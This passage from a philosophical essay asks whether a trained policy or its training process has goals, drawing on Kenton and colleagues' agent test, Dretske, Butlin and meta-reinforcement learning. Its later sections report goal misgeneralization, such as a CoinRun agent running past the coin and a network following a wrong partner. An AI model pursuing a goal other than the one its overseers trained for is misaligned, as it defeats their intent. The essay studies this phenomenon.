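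Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a task that comes closer than slot machines to testing whether a policy can combine separate facts, as the rats did. The first of two choices usually leads to one room and the second to another, but each occasionally leads to the other's room. The chance of a reward in each room changes over time. Suppose the first choice happens to lead to the second choice's usual room, and the room contains a reward. A model-free learner would repeat the first choice because it led to a reward, while a learner with a model would switch to the second choice, which usually leads to that room. The trained network behaved like the learner with a model while its weights were fixed, even though the algorithm that trained it was model-free.

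Later work extended this to far more varied tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) trained a transformer with a long memory in a simulated 3D world with a vast number of possible tasks. The network is given a description of its goal but has to discover some of the rules, such as what happens when two objects touch, by experiment. On new tasks it improved over a handful of attempts, about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. It responds both to a stated goal and to rules it discovers. The new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show how it would perform in a different kind of world.

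These policies choose actions about as directly as the chess networks do, so speed alone can't explain why a chess network doesn't respond to a new goal. Its developers never varied the goal of the game during training, and they gave it no input or memory that could reveal a change. A network trained on ordinary chess, Horde and antichess, with the rules as part of its input, could still choose moves in milliseconds and might pass the test that current chess networks fail. The Chess960 results suggest that it would do less well on a variant too different from those three.

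## Crediting the goal to the training process

A trained chess network can't adapt if checkmate starts to count as a loss, but the process that trained it could have. If AlphaZero's programmers had reversed the score for finished games before training began, the same training program would have produced a network that avoids giving checkmate. So perhaps the goal belongs to the larger system, which includes the self-play games and the program that adjusts the weights, rather than to the network alone.

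### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses this idea to define agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper objects that measures based on compression could classify the rock as an agent that wants to stop the water, because they consider only what a system actually does.

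Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. These two numbers swap if the cheese is usually on the left instead. They also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen side only 25 percent of the time, in which case a mouse that wants the cheese should set off in the wrong direction.

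The mouse can adapt only to changes it has a chance to notice, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention. A mechanism intervention changes a rule that applies in every trial, such as the odds that the cheese is on the right, so the mouse can learn about the change and adjust. An object-level intervention changes what happens in one trial after the mouse has finished learning, for example by putting it in the left square once. The mouse has no chance to learn about this change, so failing to adapt to it isn't evidence that the mouse lacks a goal.

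The method also separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter delivers cheese equally often wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will then ignore changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. In a second check, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, so an agent has no reason to adapt its choice to anything. A weathervane keeps turning with the wind even if nothing depends on where it points, so it isn't turning to achieve a goal.

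Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments, repeated for every part of a system, correctly identify its decisions and goals. They assume, among other things, that agents always choose the best available option and that the experimenter can change every mechanism in a way the agents notice.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy's weights no longer change. They consider it an important insight that simple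 agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

A chess network's policy will therefore reflect a rule change made before training, which is a mechanism intervention. It will not reflect a change made during a game, but a second training run could take that change into account.

### What triggers a move and what explains the trigger

The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a related distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. The heat is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. The structuring cause is whatever led to that wiring. Perhaps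 the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, gives a simpler example in which moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

Dretske treats learning as a structuring cause in which meaning plays a part. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. A brain state already occurs in the rat whenever the light is on, but at first it has no effect on its paw. During training, this state comes to cause pressing because it is a reliable sign of the light. According to Dretske, the state then represents the light, and its meaning helps explain why the rat presses.

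We need both kinds of cause to explain the chess transformer's habit of switching between winning plans. The triggering cause of each move is the position on the board. The structuring cause is the training data, in which Ruoss and colleagues gave near and distant forced mates the same label. Nobody could learn about this labeling from a single game, and examining the weights might not reveal it either.

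Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that when people ask why someone did something, they don't ask about that person's learning history. If a person had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain their actions by their reasons. Ludwig also argues that meaning comes too late to explain why a brain state causes a behavior. On Dretske's account, the state acquires its meaning by being recruited to cause the behavior, so it has the meaning only once it already causes the behavior. The earlier correlation between the state and the light explains the connection instead.

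The second objection applies to networks too. If "the network plays to win" means only that winning moves shaped its weights, the statement is about past training. It can explain why the weights are as they are, but it doesn't identify anything in the network that now selects the moves.

### Learning from later consequences

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) uses Dretske's theory to argue that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct answer. Butlin first shows that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, develops internal patterns that occur when it receives a picture of a panda. Training links these patterns to the answer "panda" because they indicate pandas. AlexNet therefore satisfies Dretske's conditions,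 although it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training compares each answer only with the correct label. A reinforcement learner's reward and next situation both depend on what it just did.

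A learner can come to prefer an action that gives no reward by itself. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.2 immediately and ends the episode. Another gives no reward but leads to a second situation, where the only action gives a reward of 1. The learner starts with a value of zero for every action, and after each step it moves the value halfway toward the reward plus the value of the best next action. The first time it takes the longer route, the value of the final action rises to 0.5, and the value of the opening action stays at zero. The second time, the value of the opening action moves halfway toward 0.5 and reaches 0.25. This is more than 0.2, so the learner now prefers the longer route.

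Butlin's view of trained policies is nearly the opposite of Kenton and colleagues'. Butlin counts an output as an action if it has the right kind of history, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning is still an agent after its weights stop changing. A program that only plans with a model its programmer supplied, such as a handwritten tree search for checkmate, isn't an agent for Butlin because it hasn't learned anything, even though it compares outcomes explicitly.

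This sounds less strange given what Butlin means by a goal. In Butlin's sense, only whole systems that learned to produce outputs for their long-term results have goals. The goal provides a standard for judging whether the system's actions succeed or fail. A heart can also work well or badly, because evolution gave it a function, but it has no goals. Butlin explicitly doesn't try to draw psychologists' distinction between goal-directed behavior and habit, so a rat that presses a lever out of habit could still have a goal in Butlin's sense.

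The field's vocabulary can make such conclusions seem more obvious than they are. Textbooks were calling policies "agents" in 1995, long before deep networks, so the name is not evidence that a trained network plans, and the word "policy" leaves the question open. There is some reason to expect more planning from reinforcement learning than from training on labels, because labels specify the answer for each position, while a single reward at the end of a game allows many strategies. But Leela's network learned to match a search's choices and still represents future moves, so imitation can produce look-ahead too.

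### Two networks that play the same moves

Suppose one network learned chess by playing against itself and another by copying Stockfish, and both choose the same move in every position. Nobody could tell from their games which network was which. If they also had the same weights, nobody could tell by studying their internal computations either.

Butlin denies that a copy of this kind is an agent, even if the original is. Winning helps explain the copy's moves, since Stockfish chose the labels by searching for wins. But the copy's own training only compared its answers with those labels. The training procedure would have been the same if the labels had come from a program that searched for ways to lose, though the resulting network would play terribly.

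Kenton and colleagues' test is to consider what would happen if the rules changed and both networks were trained again. Self-play under the new rules would produce a network that avoids giving checkmate. Training the other network to copy Stockfish would produce the same network as before, unless someone also changed Stockfish. This second training process adapts to the new rules only if we count Stockfish and its programmers as part of it.

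An example from Kenton and colleagues supports drawing the boundary this widely. A recommendation system learns to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of its users, without using their actual clicks. If engineers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and therefore what the system recommends. So the system adapts, through the model, to its effects on people. A copied chess network could be connected to winning through Stockfish in a similar way, provided that someone updates Stockfish when the rules change.

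The table applies the two tests to four kinds of player, without counting the training process as part of the player.

| Player | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | Did it learn from the later effects of its outputs? (Butlin) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten search for checkmate | Yes, if the change reaches its copy of the rules | No |
| Network trained by self-play, weights fixed | No | Yes |
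| Network copied from Stockfish | No | No |
| Network that adapts through its memory | Yes, for the kinds of change it has learned to handle | Yes, with a possible exception for slot machines |

AlphaZero's network is a less clear case for Butlin than the table suggests. Its policy output is trained to match a target for each position, as in supervised learning. The target comes from a search, and the value estimates that guide the search are trained on the results of games. So the learning is sensitive to later consequences only if "the system" includes the search and the self-play.

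*Chessformer* describes a network that Monroe and colleagues trained on an older network's games. Its own moves had no effect on its training data, so by Butlin's standard it isn't an agent. Butlin holds that systems become agents gradually as they learn, so the network presumably started becoming one when Miłosz and colleagues trained it further on its own games. That training raised its rating by only about 17 points. Anyone who wants "agent" to mark a large difference in what a system does will find Butlin's standard hard to accept.

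The origin of a policy does help predict what further training will do to it. Millidge points out in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one arrives at the best estimate its data supports. If Stockfish misjudges a type of endgame, a larger network trained for longer to imitate it will reproduce the misjudgment more faithfully, whereas a self-play system given more computing power might discover the mistake. Millidge concludes that people who want to control an amortized system must consider its training data as well as its reward.

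### What evolution selects and what animals pursue

Natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, but few animals do anything that resembles counting offspring. A robin flees from hawks and looks for worms because robins that behaved differently left fewer descendants. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as executing adaptations instead of maximizing fitness. In the 1980s, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose color and texture resemble those of a very large female. Before there were bottles, mating with whatever had that color and texture had worked well.

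Butlin compares learning with natural selection. Selection preserves traits in a population that have certain effects and changes or removes others, and training does the same to the weights in a network. In both cases, we can explain why a feature exists by what earlier versions of it did. But a feature doesn't have a function just because it persists. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function.

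If natural selection is like training and an animal is like a trained policy, crediting the goal to the training process seems to imply that evolution has goals and animals don't. Kenton and colleagues avoid this conclusion because they apply their test to the animal itself. People pass the test because they usually change what they do when told that their actions will have different effects, and they can do this without further evolution.

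The comparison also fails because most animals keep learning. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas discusses the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by an agent's goals can be understood as maximizing its expected total reward. A researcher designs the reward for a machine, but an animal's brain must somehow produce a reward from what it senses, such as the taste of an apple. One proposal is that evolution supplied the mechanisms that do this.

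A rat therefore has a training process inside it. Evolution shaped its taste for sugar, and that taste shapes what it learns during its life. When the rat falls ill after eating sucrose pellets, its brain lowers their value. AlphaZero's finished network has no such mechanism, since the program that scored its games was never part of it. One of the rat's habits is a better comparison for the network than the whole rat.

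### A policy that pursues something else

The goal can't be credited only to the training process, because what training rewarded and how well the policy learned to get it don't fully describe the policy. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right past pits and monsters. The only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the character often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

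This policy kept its skills and used them to reach a different place, whereas one that had simply become worse at the game would have fallen into pits. Suppose the character can reach either the coin or the end first in each of 100 new levels, and it goes for the end in 80. By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, assuming that it is heading for the end improves the predictions by 0.19 per level, or 19 in all, which amounts to odds of about 200 million to one over random guessing. Assuming that it is heading for the coin does no better than chance, unless the observer may assume that it avoids the coin.

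A defender of the training view can reply that the training process had no clear goal either, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together and the rewards favored neither. This is true of the rewards the network received, but the training process would have responded if the researchers had moved the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in even a small share of the training levels, the network learned to go for it much more often. The process therefore passes Kenton and colleagues' test with the coin as the goal, even though the policy it originally produced heads for the end of the level.

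It is harder to say exactly what the policy pursues. All the levels run from left to right, so "reach the end" and "keep going right" predict the same behavior. The second sounds more like a habit than a goal. Telling them apart would require levels that end somewhere other than the far right.

Rohin Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in 2022 with a network that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. It learned to follow an expert partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the network followed this partner and kept losing points. "Follow the partner" therefore describes its behavior across both cases better than "visit the spheres in the right order", which is what it was rewarded for.

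In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked for such a target inside a policy network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In other mazes, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. The researchers found 11 channels that tracked where the cheese was. By editing the activations in these channels, they could partly steer the network to squares they had picked, without further training. No description of the training process includes anything they could have edited in this way to change where the policy was heading.

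### Several objectives in one training process

Training may have more than one objective, even when the resulting policy behaves as its designers intended. AlphaZero's network is trained to match the search's visit counts and to predict game results, but no part of the loss directly rewards it for winning. If we attribute the goal to training, we need to know which of these is the goal.

Kenton and colleagues analyze a common training method with the same structure, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose the actions the critic scores highest, and the critic is trained to minimize the squared difference between its scores and the rewards. Their method identifies two agents with different goals. The critic responds to a change in how the actor's actions affect the world, but the actor responds only to the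 resulting change in the critic's scores. When Kenton and colleagues treat the pair as a unit, they find a single agent that pursues reward.

The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero. If a programmer reversed the score for checkmate but kept training the policy output on the old visit counts, it would keep learning the same moves. If the search also ran under the new score, the visit counts would change, and the policy output would learn to match them. Winning is therefore a goal of the whole loop of search and training, while the policy output is trained only to match the search.

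The more useful description depends on what needs explaining. "The loop pursues wins" predicts what will happen if the rules change before training, while "the policy output learns to match visit counts" better explains the mismatch that Miłosz and colleagues described between imitating a search and playing well without one. Anyone who credits the goal to the training process must therefore also say which part of it they mean.

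### After the training has ended

Training may have ended years before a policy makes a particular decision. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer DragonGod argued in the essay *Consequentialism is in the stars not ourselves* that when a system's behavior looks as if it was chosen for its consequences, most of the optimization happened in the process that selected the system. This is plausible for chess networks if optimization is measured by computation. By the rough estimates above, training AlphaZero took as many operations as the finished network would need to choose 25 trillion moves.

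One reader replied that "work done" is the wrong measure for many practical purposes. In chess, for example, the training program can't affect any game once training is over. Someone who wants to stop the network from winning then has to change its weights, change its input, or switch it off.

Kenton and colleagues could answer that their verdict holds even when the training process isn't running, because it concerns what would have happened if the world had been different when the policy was made. That explains well where the policy's behavior came from. But the combined system of trainer and policy can no longer respond to anything new, so calling it an agent is a poor guide to what will happen if the rules change.

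By contrast, *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) ignores a system's history and defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. By this definition, a handwritten tree search is a good candidate and AlexNet isn't. Leela's network is a partial candidate, since it represents future moves along a few lines, and sometimes along two competing ones. It would make no difference whether the network had learned this from its own games or from someone else's.

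Policies that adapt through memory are a more direct problem for the view that only training has the goal. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy "in general" isn't an agent because it is frozen. But a meta-learned policy can change its behavior when its actions start to have different effects, even though its weights are frozen. Like the mouse in the example, a recurrent network can learn about a change over repeated trials, using its memory. It therefore passes the test without its trainer, at least for changes similar to those in its training.

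Butlin's account has trouble with a simple version of such a policy. Butlin says systems for solving slot-machine problems generally aren't agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the state of the machines. But it does change what the player knows. In the earlier example with two pulls left, the better first choice was the machine less likely to pay out, because its result helped the player choose the last pull. A network trained to make this choice has learned to select an output for the sake of what it can do afterwards, which is what Butlin requires of an agent.

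### Origin and control

These arguments fit together better if the goal is credited to both training and the policy. Training explains where the goal came from, including why a network plays sacrifices that lead to mate, why a copy of Stockfish repeats Stockfish's mistakes, and what a new version would do if the designers changed the reward. The policy determines what the system does now, such as which move it plays next or whether the character runs past the coin. An engineer who wants a different result from the system already in use has to change the policy.

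How credit is divided between the policy and the training process varies from one policy to another. AlphaZero's network controls its moves, but only the training process can replace its goal. Other policies take over part of the training process's role. A user can give a goal-conditioned policy a new goal without retraining it, and a policy with a memory can discover for itself that its actions have new effects. In both cases, the training tasks limit which new goals or effects the policy can handle.

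To understand the CoinRun network, we need to know both how it was trained and how it behaves. Someone who knows only the reward will expect it to collect the coin, but it runs to the end of each level instead. Watching it do this doesn't reveal that it would have learned to collect the coin if a few of the training levels had been different.
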